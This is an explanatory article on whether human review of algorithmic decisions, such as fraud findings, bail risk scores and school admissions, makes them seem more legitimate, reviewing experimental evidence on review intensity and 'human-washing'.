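# Human review and the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic decisions

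## What counts as human review, and what is perceived legitimacy?

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person checks an algorithm's output about somebody and has the power to confirm or change it. Lawmakers often require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Human review is appealing partly because a person may catch a mistake. It may also make decisions easier to accept, since people who dislike having a machine alone settle their case may accept the same decision more readily if an official has signed it, whether or not the official did much before signing.

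The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency made such decisions both with and without an official. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), flagged people for fraud and sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. If they did not answer, the system charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any official looking at the file. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Even when a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent of the alleged frauds were errors. The difference between the two rates is not a reliable measure of the effect of review, because the reviewed files may have differed from the rest. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

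The accused claimant in Michigan is the *decision subject*, the person about whom the agency decides. The *human reviewer* is the official who can confirm or change the output, before it takes effect or on appeal. A *hybrid decision* is one in which an algorithm recommends and a person has the formal final say, whether or not that person can review the recommendation effectively. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. They do not require the individual to be effective, because the law often puts people in that position without the means to do the job. European data protection law sets a higher standard, requiring competence and authority to change the output. The looser definition is more useful for studying perceptions, since a decision subject can often see little more than that a person took part.

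### The possible arrangements

Organisations can divide the work between a person and an algorithm in at least six ways.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | An official assesses the case and decides without any computed prediction | A caseworker reads a claimant's file |
| Algorithm as adviser | The algorithm supplies a score or recommendation, which the official weighs with other material | A judge consults a risk score before a bail decision |
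| Human supervising every output | The algorithm proposes an answer in each case and an official checks it | An investigator signs off each fraud finding |
| Human seeing only uncertain cases | The algorithm settles the cases in which its confidence is high and passes on the rest | An inspector receives only the doubtful reports |
| Human on appeal | The algorithm decides, and an official looks if the decision subject objects | A rejected applicant asks for a second look |
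| Algorithm alone | The algorithm decides and nobody can override it in the individual case | MiDAS without a reviewer |

Criminal courts are a familiar example of the adviser arrangement. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) discusses it for pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court described the risk software COMPAS as merely one tool, and left judges free to rely on some portions of an assessment and reject others. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) calls this advisory control and contrasts it with supervisory control, in which a person monitors either all of the algorithm's outputs or only those with low confidence. A supervisor starts from the algorithm's finished answer and has to find a reason to change it, rather than weighing a score as one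 input among several.

The categories in the last two rows of the table have unclear boundaries. Crootof and colleagues would arguably count review on objection as a human in the loop, provided that it comes before the decision takes effect. "Algorithm alone" means only that nobody intervenes in the individual case, since people still chose the training data, framed the question and put the answer to use.

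Review arrangements with the same name can differ in how much work the reviewer does. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) reports an experiment that examines this difference. In two of its four procedures, a computer assesses the facts and an official with discretion has the final say. In one of these, the official always analyses the case separately before deciding. In the other, the official usually follows the computer's assessment and analyses the case only sometimes. The two procedures differ in *review intensity*, which is how thoroughly the reviewer examines a case.

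*Discretion*, the reviewer's real authority and ability to depart from the output, is a separate matter. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, illustrates its value with a system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. A reviewer with discretion can see that this answer defeats the purpose of the question, but one whose only task is to confirm that the form is complete will pass it, however long they spend on the file. Review that exists on paper but has little or no influence on outcomes is *nominal review*.

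### Legitimacy, fairness and trust

The word "legitimacy" has two meanings here. The textbook chapter uses it mainly for the moral question of whether it is justifiable to use automated methods at all in a given setting. The answer depends on reasons, so a survey cannot settle it. But the chapter also points out that institutions need people to believe that they are broadly in line with social values, and that people who lose this belief find ways to resist, notably through the law. This second meaning is *perceived legitimacy*, the belief that a decision-maker or procedure is entitled to decide and that one should accept the result. The public can detest a sound procedure, and it can also accept a bad one because an official's name is on the letter, which is a separate moral problem.

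*Perceived procedural fairness* is a narrower concept. It is how fair people think the process behind a decision was, regardless of the outcome. Outcome fairness, which psychologists call distributive fairness, concerns the result. A claimant may agree that the agency was right to refuse her and still object that nobody listened. The psychologist Jason Colquitt's widely used scale, as Yurrita and colleagues explain, also measures interpersonal fairness (whether the decision-maker treated people with respect) and informational fairness (what people learned about the decision).

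Trust is also a separate concept. In the model that Yurrita and colleagues adopt, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and it depends partly on that party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Someone may think software is very capable and still think it unfair to have software as a judge.

Most experiments on human review measure perceived procedural fairness. The work of the psychologist Tom Tyler links their results to legitimacy and behaviour. On the podcast Common Law, Tyler said the core argument of his book *Why People Obey the Law* is that, in everyday life, whether people think the law is legitimate matters as much as whether they expect to be caught and punished. He also distinguished compliance from acceptance. People follow a rule while a police officer stands in front of them, but getting them to follow it after the officer has left is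 harder.

The evidence comes largely from people's dealings with the authorities. In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler drew on interviews with 652 people with recent personal experience of the police or courts, and found that the fairness of the procedure had a major influence on their satisfaction with the outcome and their view of the authorities. *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support* used two surveys of New Yorkers to compare procedural fairness with three other explanations of why people regard the police as legitimate: risk, police performance and the fair distribution of outcomes. Procedural fairness was the key factor. Legitimacy in turn strongly influenced compliance with the law, cooperation with the police and support for giving them more powers, among both white and minority residents.

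Tyler's account of procedural fairness in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* may help explain why the presence of a person affects perceived legitimacy. He divides fairness judgments into two dimensions: the quality of decision making, where people look for voice and neutrality, and interpersonal treatment, where they look for trust and respect. An algorithm may do well on neutrality, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach note, yet leave people feeling treated as a mere data point.

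Still, applying Tyler's results on police officers and judges to software is an extrapolation. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia make it explicitly for AI judges in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, arguing that citizens' compliance with the law could suffer if they see machine-run proceedings as less fair. They define the *human-AI fairness gap* as the difference in perceived fairness between the same procedure run by a human and by an algorithm. Their experiments measure this gap, but they infer the loss of compliance from the older research.

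### How the experiments work

Researchers mostly use *vignette experiments*, in which participants rate a described situation whose details vary at random. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about one of four procedures: a human alone, a computer alone, or one of the two hybrids described above. They read about that procedure in predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and after each setting rated its fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). Because assignment was random, a difference between group averages too large to be sampling noise must come from the procedure. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, applied the same logic to bail, sentencing and arbitration with 7,651 participants.

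Such a rating scale has no fixed unit and no passing mark. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's data, the average ratings for all four procedures lay between 4.64 and 5.20, above the midpoint of 4. That spread of 0.56 points is about a third of the standard deviation of 1.55 that they assumed in their sensitivity analysis. Ratings also varied with reading order, falling from an average of 5.05 for the first vignette a participant saw to 4.78 for the third, a drop about half as large as the spread between procedures. Absolute scores therefore carry little information, much less than comparisons between randomly formed groups.

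Results can also depend on whether participants see the procedures together or separately. Yurrita and colleagues describe an experiment by the public administration researcher Rosanna Nagtegaal in which, for complex tasks, participants preferred the hybrid to the human decision-maker when they saw both side by side, but not when separate groups each saw one. Outside experiments, decision subjects normally see only one procedure.

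In a *conjoint experiment*, participants choose between options that differ in several features at once. Suppose they choose between two appeal procedures, and a computer randomly sets who reviews the case, how long the review takes and how often it goes wrong. A procedure with a human reviewer is then as likely to be slow as a procedure without one. If participants choose the human-reviewed procedures 58 percent of the time and the others 42 percent, a human reviewer raises the chance that a procedure is chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over all the combinations of speed and accuracy. The same calculation for waiting time shows how much delay people would accept to get a human reviewer.

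Both methods ask about imaginary cases. Economists call the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences hypothetical bias. The studies tabulated in the second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) suggest that the direction of this bias is hard to predict. In one study of food choices, people who believed that their answers had consequences were willing to pay more. In a study of renewable energy, believing that the survey would affect policy made people less sensitive to cost, while believing that they would really have to pay made them more sensitive to it. These studies are not directly about fairness ratings, but they are a reason not to assume that people would rate a real decision the way they rate an imaginary one.

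Decision subjects also know things that survey participants don't, including the outcome. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants judged each procedure without learning how any case ended, and they were paid $1.50 for about eight minutes spent on the vignettes. When asked whether they would want the procedure if the decision affected them personally, they answered much as they did about its use on the general public. A personal stake may make little difference, or imagining one may be a poor substitute for having one. Yurrita and colleagues came closer to studying real decision subjects by interviewing 21 people who let out holiday homes about a system for detecting illegal rentals. These proxy decision subjects had a real interest in the matter, but no actual decision had been made against them. Tyler's 652 interviewees had experienced real decisions, so their answers are stronger evidence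 of how people react to decisions about themselves, although the vignettes provide better evidence of cause and effect because they used random assignment.

### What the human might be there to do

Whether a reviewer is any use depends on what the reviewer is for, and rules that require one seldom spell this out. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, which can overlap in one person:

- Corrective: catching plain errors, adjusting a general rule to an unusual case (a doctor who knows that this patient refuses blood transfusions), or counteracting bias.
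- Resilience: taking over when the system fails, or shutting it down.
- Justificatory: giving reasons that the decision subject can accept or contest.
- Dignitary: showing respect for the decision subject by not leaving a serious matter to a machine.
- Accountability: bearing the legal or moral responsibility, with or without real control over the result.
- Stand-in: serving as proof that somebody has done something about the worries over automation.
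- Friction: slowing the process down.
- Warm body: keeping a human in a job, for which presence is enough.
- Interface: linking the system to its users, for instance by entering their information or explaining its results.

Different roles require different powers. To correct errors, a reviewer must be able to change the output. To justify a decision honestly, a reviewer must understand how the algorithm reached it but need not be able to change it. A reviewer who is there to absorb liability needs no power. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. They also warn that people can use a more respectable role to disguise a less respectable one, as when a profession defends its jobs by arguing that only its members can catch the machine's mistakes.

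## Does adding a human reviewer make an algorithmic decision seem fairer?

Usually it does, if the alternative is an algorithm that decides alone. But the gain tends to be small, and several experiments found none.

### Two baselines

The answer depends on what people compare the decision with when a human and an algorithm make it together. Fairness ratings may rise when an agency puts an official over an automated system, because people compare the result with a decision made by the algorithm alone. Ratings may fall when a court buys risk software for its judges, because people were used to a judge deciding without it.

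In an online experiment in Germany in April 2019, 572 unpaid volunteers read a text of about 250 words on how the European Union sets its annual budget. One group read that politicians decide, another that an AI system decides, and a third that an AI system proposes a budget which politicians then pass. All three groups saw the same pie chart of spending and answered on five-point scales. The third, hybrid process scored 0.28 points higher than the AI system alone on whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate, and 0.37 points higher on acceptance of the resulting budget. It scored about the same as politicians alone on both measures, but 0.26 points lower on whether citizens could take part in the decision and influence it.

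The result may not carry over to a benefit claim, which is a decision about one person rather than a budget. The participants also seem to have found it hard to imagine politicians having no role. Those who read that the AI system decides alone still rated the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5, against 3.41 in the hybrid group. If they assumed that a person was still in charge, the experiment underestimates the effect of adding a human.

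In criminal courts, judges already make the decisions, so the usual change is to add an algorithm rather than a human reviewer. Simmons (2018), in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*, pointed out that scholars writing about these tools had not yet discussed whether people would accept them as legitimate. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, tested a version of that question with 1,800 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about sentencing. The judge relied on expertise alone, on both expertise and an AI tool, or fully on the tool. Participants answered questions about procedural justice and legitimacy, then chose words that fitted the judge from a list of positive, neutral and negative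 words. The word score is the number of positive words chosen minus the number of negative ones.

| Average rating | Expertise alone | Expertise and AI tool | Full reliance on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Word score | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

All the steps from left to right are statistically significant. On the two five-point scales, each step is small, at about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. The word score differed much more, with the judge who used both sources scoring about 0.8 standard deviations above the judge who relied fully on the tool. This may be because most items in the two scales concern judges in general, such as whether they are fair and impartial, and a short story about one judge will hardly change anyone's view of the whole profession.

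The right-hand column also has a judge, but one who relies fully on the tool and so comes close to rubber-stamping. The change from that column to the middle one therefore shows the value of a judge who contributes something, rather than the value of having a judge at all. The loss from the left column to the middle one is easier to interpret.

Black participants who read about sentencing were an exception to the overall pattern. On average, they rated the judge who relied fully on the tool higher for procedural justice (3.49) than the judge who combined it with expertise (3.32). Fine and colleagues suggest that people from communities with experience of judicial bias may see AI as a way to limit a judge's discretion. That is plausible, but Black participants who read about bail showed the reverse pattern, with 3.09 for full reliance and 3.36 for the combination. Each of these averages comes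 from only about a hundred people.

A smaller and more recent experiment found no loss in perceived fairness from adding AI to a human judge. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) told 264 participants that a legal decision came from a human, an AI, or both. Participants rated the AI's decisions significantly lower on procedural and interactional fairness, and rated the hybrid decisions much like the human ones. With about 88 people per group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed a loss of the size that Fine and colleagues measured.

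### A professional who oversees the program

*Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) reports the largest gains in perceived legitimacy from adding a human reviewer. In the study, 294 people in the United States each rated 30 short vignettes in which a computer program made a public decision: which potholes to repair, how to divide school funds, where to send police patrols, which health services a patient receives under a public insurance scheme, or who leaves prison early on parole. Participants read that between 10 and 50 percent of the decisions had turned out to be wrong. The last sentence varied the safeguard, with the organisation hiring a professional to oversee the decision, notifying citizens that a program made it, or doing neither. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, using a slider that ran from −100 to +100 without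 visible numbers.

Ratings averaged 8.94 with the overseer, −3.86 with notice and −26.39 with neither. In a regression that controls for the other features, ratings were 11 points higher with the overseer than with notice, and 34 points higher than with neither. In the version with neither safeguard, participants were told explicitly that the organisation did not notify citizens or provide any oversight, which no agency would say in a real letter. Part of the 34-point difference is probably a reaction to that statement rather than an effect of the overseer.

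Each additional ten percentage points of wrong decisions lowered the program's score by 10.8 points. The 11-point gain from a hired overseer, compared with notice alone, therefore offset about ten more wrong decisions in every hundred. The researchers varied oversight and the error rate independently, so this gain did not come from participants reading about fewer errors.

The gain over notice also differed by decision. It was 19 points for parole, 17 for policing, 13 for health services, 9 for school funds and 2 for potholes, though the pothole gain could have been chance. Waldman and Martin had predicted the opposite, that an overseer would help least in the most important decisions. People rated the program as less legitimate for parole and health services than for potholes when it had no overseer, but the type of decision made no significant difference when it had one.

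In this experiment, the hybrid even got higher ratings than humans alone. A separate group of 305 people rated the same decisions when a group of individuals made them instead of the program, and their ratings averaged −8.72. This seems to contradict the finding on judges, but the vignettes gave participants reasons to rate the humans poorly. The humans had no oversight and, like the program, made mistakes in 10 to 50 percent of cases, and participants punished human mistakes more harshly than a program's. In some vignettes, the humans based their decisions on people's online browsing, which participants held against humans much more than against a program.

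When the same two researchers asked next about private companies, adding an overseer no longer raised perceived legitimacy. In the scenarios in Martin and Waldman (2022), *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, a program chose a person's advertisements or songs, removed videos from a platform, selected job applicants or settled insurance claims. Respondents used the same slider as before, and the sentence about the overseer was nearly the same. Four of the nine surveys, with 1,959 respondents in all, varied what the company told the individual about its safeguards. Compared with a notice that a program had made the decision, mentioning an overseer lowered legitimacy by 6.5 points in one survey and had no significant effect in the other three. Mentioning an impact assessment, in which the company studies the effects of its system, lowered it in two surveys and had no effect in the other two.

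Only the right to appeal to a review board raised perceived legitimacy in some surveys and lowered it in none. It added 4.5 points in one survey and 8.3 in another, but had no measurable effect in the two surveys where participants also learned that the program had used an irrelevant factor, such as race or the day of the week. Decisions that went against the individual received an average rating of 17.9 with a right to appeal, compared with −4.1 in a survey that mentioned no safeguard. For favourable decisions, the right to appeal made no significant difference. Martin and Waldman treat the board as a human authority, so human review did help in these surveys when the person affected could request it.

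An overseer may have helped the parole board and not the insurer because people see a company's procedures as serving the company, even when the reviewer is a professional, since the company pays that person. The researchers had considered in advance that people might think this way. The difference might also come from the error information in the vignettes. Readers of the public-sector vignettes had just learned that up to half of the decisions were wrong, which gave them a clear reason to want an overseer. The company vignettes contained no error rate. Because the experiments changed the sector and the error information together, they cannot separate these two explanations.

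### Experiments that found no effect

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, came closer than the other experiments to testing people subject to a real decision. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks where a "Master" qualification gives access to better-paid work. Participants read that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award this qualification. After they gave their worker number, the researchers told them that the algorithm had examined their record and that they had passed or failed. The result was random, but the researchers explained this only at the end, so until then participants had reason to believe that an algorithm had judged them.

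About half had read that staff would then consider the algorithm's decision case by case, and the rest that the algorithm made the final decision. Participants had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before continuing. Among the 579 people analyzed, the human reviewer raised perceived fairness by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero (the margin of error runs from -0.13 to 0.31). By comparison, failing lowered the rating by 1.04 points, and learning that the algorithm made far more errors for some demographic groups than for others lowered it by 0.40.

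In their data, the estimated effect of the human reviewer was 0.42 points lower among people who had failed than among people who had passed, a difference just short of statistical significance. This may be due to chance, but it deserves more attention than it got. If it is real, a reviewer does less for perceived fairness among people who have been turned down, who are the most likely to complain.

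Wang and colleagues suspect that their descriptions were too weak to have an effect, because participants either did not believe them or could not tell what difference such arrangements make. The message with the result may have added to the problem, since it mentioned only the algorithm, not what the staff had done. The participants' comments suggest that human involvement may also have made the process seem fairer to some and less fair to others, leaving no average effect. One participant wanted some human oversight to make the process fairer, while another thought it fair because no Amazon employee could introduce human error.

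A later experiment, reported in a chapter of Yurrita Semperena's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, tested human oversight along with two other safeguards in European data protection law. Participants recruited online judged an algorithmic loan decision that came with or without an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations and appeals improved perceptions of informational and procedural fairness, but Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. In their scenario, the human supervised only the cases in which the algorithm's confidence was low, so applicants could not count on anyone having seen their file. In their next experiment, on illegal holiday rentals, people viewed a hybrid system more favourably than a fully automated one.

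### Why the results differ

The effect sizes are easier to compare as percentages of each scale's length. This conversion is crude, because a slider and a list of seven answers work differently, but it shows which results really conflict.

| Experiment | Compared with | What the human does | Effect of the human, in percent of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldman and Martin, public decisions | No notice and no oversight | A professional oversees the decision | +17 |
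| Waldman and Martin, public decisions | Notice | A professional oversees the decision | +5.5 |
| German experiment on the EU budget | AI system alone | Politicians pass its proposal | +7 (fairness of the process) |
| Fine and colleagues, judges | Judge relies fully on the tool | Judge also uses expertise | +3.5 (procedural justice) |
| Wang and colleagues, worker qualification | Algorithm alone | Staff consider each case | +1.5 (not significant) |
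| Martin and Waldman, companies | Notice | A professional oversees the decision | −3 in one survey, between −1.4 and +0.1 in three (not significant) |

Some of the disagreement is sampling error. The margin of error in the experiment on worker qualifications runs from about −2 to +5 percent of the scale. The effect found for judges is well within that range, so the two experiments do not contradict each other, even though only one effect was significant. Sampling error is a less likely explanation for the company survey results. The three surveys without a significant effect had estimates precise enough to make a gain of more than about 1.5 percent unlikely.

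The comparison condition explains more of the difference between the public-sector and company results. In the public-sector vignettes, notice alone raised ratings by 23 points, more than 11 percent of the slider's length. An organisation could therefore gain two-thirds of the overseer's advantage over a negligent organisation just by telling people about the program. The four company surveys compared an overseer only with other safeguards, so they show that an overseer adds nothing to legitimacy beyond what a notice provides, but not whether an overseer is better than telling people nothing.

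The stakes of a decision may also matter, and researchers have varied them within a single experiment. In the public-sector vignettes, the gain from an overseer grew from nothing for potholes to 19 points for parole. However, the gain didn't consistently rise with the stakes. In a preliminary survey, 400 people rated health services and parole as equally critical to a person's life, and school funding and policing as much less so. Yet an overseer did more for policing than for health care. Perhaps people also consider whether a decision involves coercion or suspicion of an individual. The study of judges gives mixed support for the role of stakes. On the word score, full reliance on the tool looked worse in sentencing than in bail, which left more for human expertise to add, but on the legitimacy scale the effect of AI was the same in both.

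A task's complexity may affect perceived fairness separately from its importance. *Algorithms in the court* notes that in some earlier studies the difference in perceived fairness between humans and algorithms depended on the task. *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) examined this in two survey experiments, in which 109 Dutch public employees judged decisions that managers make about staff. According to Yurrita and colleagues, a hybrid could raise perceived procedural fairness for simple tasks, but for complex tasks it was rated fairer than the human only in the side-by-side comparison. These results are suggestive at best, because the 109 participants were spread over several conditions.

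Seeing the options together may still matter in other experiments. Someone who rates 30 vignettes in a row soon notices that the last sentence keeps changing, and can compare having an overseer with having none. The workers on Mechanical Turk each read a single description, which is more realistic but doesn't allow that comparison. Repetition alone isn't enough to produce a gain, though, since the company surveys also showed each person 20 to 30 vignettes and found none.

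People who know the outcome might care less about the procedure, which could explain the Mechanical Turk result but not the company surveys. The Mechanical Turk workers knew their outcome, and whether they had passed mattered more than ten times as much as whether staff took part. Two of the company surveys stated the outcome and two did not, and adding an overseer did not make the decision seem fairer in either pair. The age of the evidence doesn't explain the differences between studies either. The German and Mechanical Turk experiments both date from early 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, yet their results disagree.

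Yurrita and colleagues suggest instead that the effect depends on the human's role. In the two experiments they discuss that found no effect, the human supervised the algorithm's finished decisions. In Nagtegaal's experiment, where a hybrid could raise perceived fairness, the algorithm advised and the human weighed its output. The results for judges fit this account, since the better-rated judge treated the tool as one input among others. The public-sector vignettes and the German experiment do not fit it. In the vignettes, a professional who only oversaw the program still raised perceived legitimacy, as did politicians in the German experiment who merely passed a finished proposal.

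This account is hard to test because participants learned so little about the human reviewer. Most of these experiments described the reviewer's role in only a sentence or two. In the public-sector vignettes, the overseer has no stated power to change a decision, and in one version is a "privacy professional", whose expertise would be in data protection rather than parole or medicine. Participants had to fill in the rest themselves, including how many of the files the reviewer read.

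## Do people notice how much the reviewer actually does?

People notice when they are told that the reviewer skips most of the files, but they seem much less sensitive to how thoroughly the reviewer looks at each file. The main evidence comes from two experiments by overlapping teams. Differences in what the participants read explain much of the apparent conflict between the results.

### Always or only sometimes

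Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told their participants more about the official's work than most experimenters do. In the policing scenario, a senior officer wants to find weapons before anyone uses them, and decides whether to order body searches of everybody in a small area of the city based on the risk of violent assaults there. In the school scenario, an admissions board with too few places wants the applicants most likely to graduate. In the refugee scenario, a case manager chooses where a refugee will live by estimating the refugee's chance of finding work in a given place.

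Each scenario had four versions: a human alone, a machine alone and two hybrids in which an official with discretion uses an algorithm. In the high-involvement hybrid, the decision "will never be based on the computer algorithm alone", because the official always makes a separate analysis. In the low-involvement hybrid, the decision will "usually" be based on the algorithm alone, and the official makes a separate analysis only sometimes. In the machine version, the algorithm orders the searches or rejects the applicant, and the official "cannot override" it.

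The two hybrids therefore differ only in how often the official examines the evidence independently, so comparing them tests that one aspect of review intensity on its own. Comparing the low-involvement hybrid with the machine version combines two differences, because the official in the hybrid both analyses some of the cases and has the authority to depart from the output. In all four versions a person collects the material, and the school board and the case manager interview the applicant or refugee even when the algorithm decides. This human contact may have made the machine version seem fairer than a system that people deal with only through a web form.

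| Average fairness (1 to 7) | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Participants responded to how thorough the review was. The high-involvement hybrid scored 0.28 to 0.43 points above the low-involvement one in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant each time.

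They did not object much to superficial review, though. Across the three settings, the low-involvement hybrid scored only 0.05 points below the human alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach conclude that people will accept a good deal of delegation, since an official who regularly just follows the machine seemed about as fair as one who worked without it. In school admissions, however, the low-involvement hybrid scored significantly lower than the human board. The researchers mention two possible reasons, the importance of school admissions and the board's deciding as a group, but the experiment could not test either.

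In policing, the officer alone scored no higher than the algorithm alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach connect this with a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Yet an officer who always made a separate analysis alongside the algorithm's scored half a point higher than either alone. Participants who doubted the police apparently still saw value in having two assessments.

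### How much of the gap a superficial review closes

These averages also show how much of the human-AI fairness gap each hybrid closes. The share is the hybrid's advantage over the machine, divided by the human's advantage over the machine:

share closed = (hybrid − machine) / (human − machine)

The low-involvement hybrid closes (4.84 − 4.64) / (4.89 − 4.64) = 0.20 / 0.25, or 80 percent, of the gap. For the high-involvement hybrid the figure is 0.56 / 0.25, or 224 percent, which means it was rated well above the human alone. An agency could read the first figure as good news for its budget, because low involvement closes most of the gap while saving most of the official's labour. High involvement saves none, because the official does the whole analysis again.

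The 80 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on a very small denominator. In policing, the human was ahead of the machine by only 0.01 points, so the formula gives a meaningless share of 2,400 percent for low involvement. The share is 79 percent in refugee placement and 36 percent in school admissions. Leaving out policing and averaging the other two settings, low involvement closes 53 percent of the gap. A superficial review therefore closes perhaps half of the gap between a human decision and a machine deciding alone, and the share varies a lot with the kind of decision.

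Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Each procedure had about 400 participants, who each gave three ratings. With the standard deviation of 1.55 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed, the margin of error for a difference between two procedures is about 0.12 points if all three ratings count as independent evidence, and about 0.21 points if a person's three ratings together carry no more information than one. The actual margin is in between, because people who give one high rating tend to give others. The low-involvement hybrid's lead of 0.20 points over the machine is close to the top of that range. The lead was statistically significant in the pooled data, including in a regression that accounted for repeated ratings by the same person, but not in policing or refugee placement separately.

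The effects are also small. The researchers report a measure called r, for which 0.1 is conventionally a small effect. For low involvement against the machine, r was 0.044, which means that a randomly chosen rating of the hybrid would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the machine about 52 or 53 times in 100, counting ties as half. For high involvement (r = 0.155), it would be higher about 59 times in 100. The procedure explains little of the variation in the ratings, most of which comes from differences between people.

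The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and were unrepresentative of the United States: 63 percent were men, and more than three-quarters had at least a four-year college degree. Men, younger people and people with more education gave higher fairness ratings, so the ratings are probably too high overall. The differences between procedures are more reliable because each person read a randomly assigned version, but they could still be larger or smaller in a sample with more older people or fewer graduates.

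### Why the thorough review seemed fairer

One explanation for the higher rating is that people expect a thorough review to catch mistakes. To test this, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants how accurate they expected the official assessment to be, again from 1 to 7. The high-involvement hybrid averaged 5.20, the low-involvement hybrid 5.01, the human alone 4.90 and the machine alone 4.83. The high-involvement hybrid scored significantly higher than each of the others. Ratings for the human alone and the machine alone did not differ significantly, although the researchers point out that statistical models usually predict better than people do.

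They then used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a procedure into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. It uses two equations:

accuracy = α₀ + αₓ · procedure + error

fairness = β₀ + βₓ · procedure + β_z · accuracy + error

Here "procedure" is 1 for the procedure under study and 0 for the human alone. The indirect effect, αₓ · β_z, is the part of the fairness difference due to beliefs about accuracy. The direct effect, βₓ, is the rest of the difference. Suppose each extra point of believed accuracy raised fairness by 0.6 points. High involvement scored 0.30 points higher than the human alone on believed accuracy, which would account for 0.18 of its 0.31-point lead on fairness. The machine scored only 0.07 points lower than the human alone on believed accuracy, which would account for 0.04 of its 0.25-point deficit on fairness.

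Expected accuracy explained a considerable part of the advantage that high human involvement had over a human deciding alone. The analysis found no significant indirect effect through expected accuracy for the machine deciding alone, so people's dislike of that option had little to do with expecting it to make more mistakes.

Accuracy also leaves much of the difference between thorough and superficial review unexplained. The two hybrids were 0.19 points apart on accuracy and 0.36 points apart on fairness, so even if each point of believed accuracy added a full point of fairness, accuracy would explain only about half of the difference. In the regression, the high-involvement hybrid was still rated significantly fairer than the low-involvement one after the researchers controlled for accuracy. With the same control, the low-involvement hybrid was rated slightly less fair than the human alone,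 though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). This is some evidence that people considered it less fair for an official to mostly follow the computer, even when they thought this was as accurate as a human deciding alone.

The mediation analysis may overstate the role of perceived accuracy. The researchers randomised the procedure but not people's beliefs about its accuracy, which participants reported right after rating its fairness. Participants who liked a procedure may have rated it highly on everything, so their fairness ratings could have influenced their accuracy ratings. Waldman and Martin's public-sector vignettes avoid this problem because they stated the error rate, and the overseer still helped.

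### A brief look by a judge

A team that includes both Hermstrüwer and Langenbach ran larger experiments on court and arbitration decisions. Chen and colleagues report that in these experiments, the hybrid procedure seemed as fair as a human one even when the judge barely checked the algorithm's recommendation.

An earlier version of the study, which Langenbach presented in Amsterdam in September 2025, had more than 4,800 observations. As Chen and colleagues describe it, participants read about one of three courts: a robot court without human oversight, a human court without algorithmic aid, or a hybrid court in which an algorithm assists the judge. In the human and hybrid courts, the judge's review was either thorough or brief. Varying the human court too was sensible, because a hasty judge may seem unfair with or without a computer. Participants considered the robot court less fair than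 the human court, and a brief review in the hybrid court fully closed the gap.

The result varied by race and politics. In the published study, the hybrid closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The earlier version found a significantly smaller gap among Black participants than among White ones. That smaller gap fits Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's data, in which Black participants rated the machine's accuracy at 5.34 and all others at 4.68, since people who think better of the machine have less reason to want a human instead.

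A smaller gap also makes "partly closed" harder to interpret. A hybrid that scores 0.1 points below a human judge leaves a fifth of a 0.5-point gap open, but half of a 0.2-point gap. The result for Black liberals could mean that a reviewer reassures them less, or that a modest shortfall looks large next to a small gap. The first reading is plausible because a judge's sign-off reassures only people who trust judges. The mixed results for Black participants in Fine and colleagues' experiment don't settle which reading is right.

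Based on the overall result, Chen and colleagues warn of human-washing. If people do not react to how closely a judge checks the algorithm, a court can get them to accept a flawed system by adding a judge who hardly checks it.

### Why the two experiments differ

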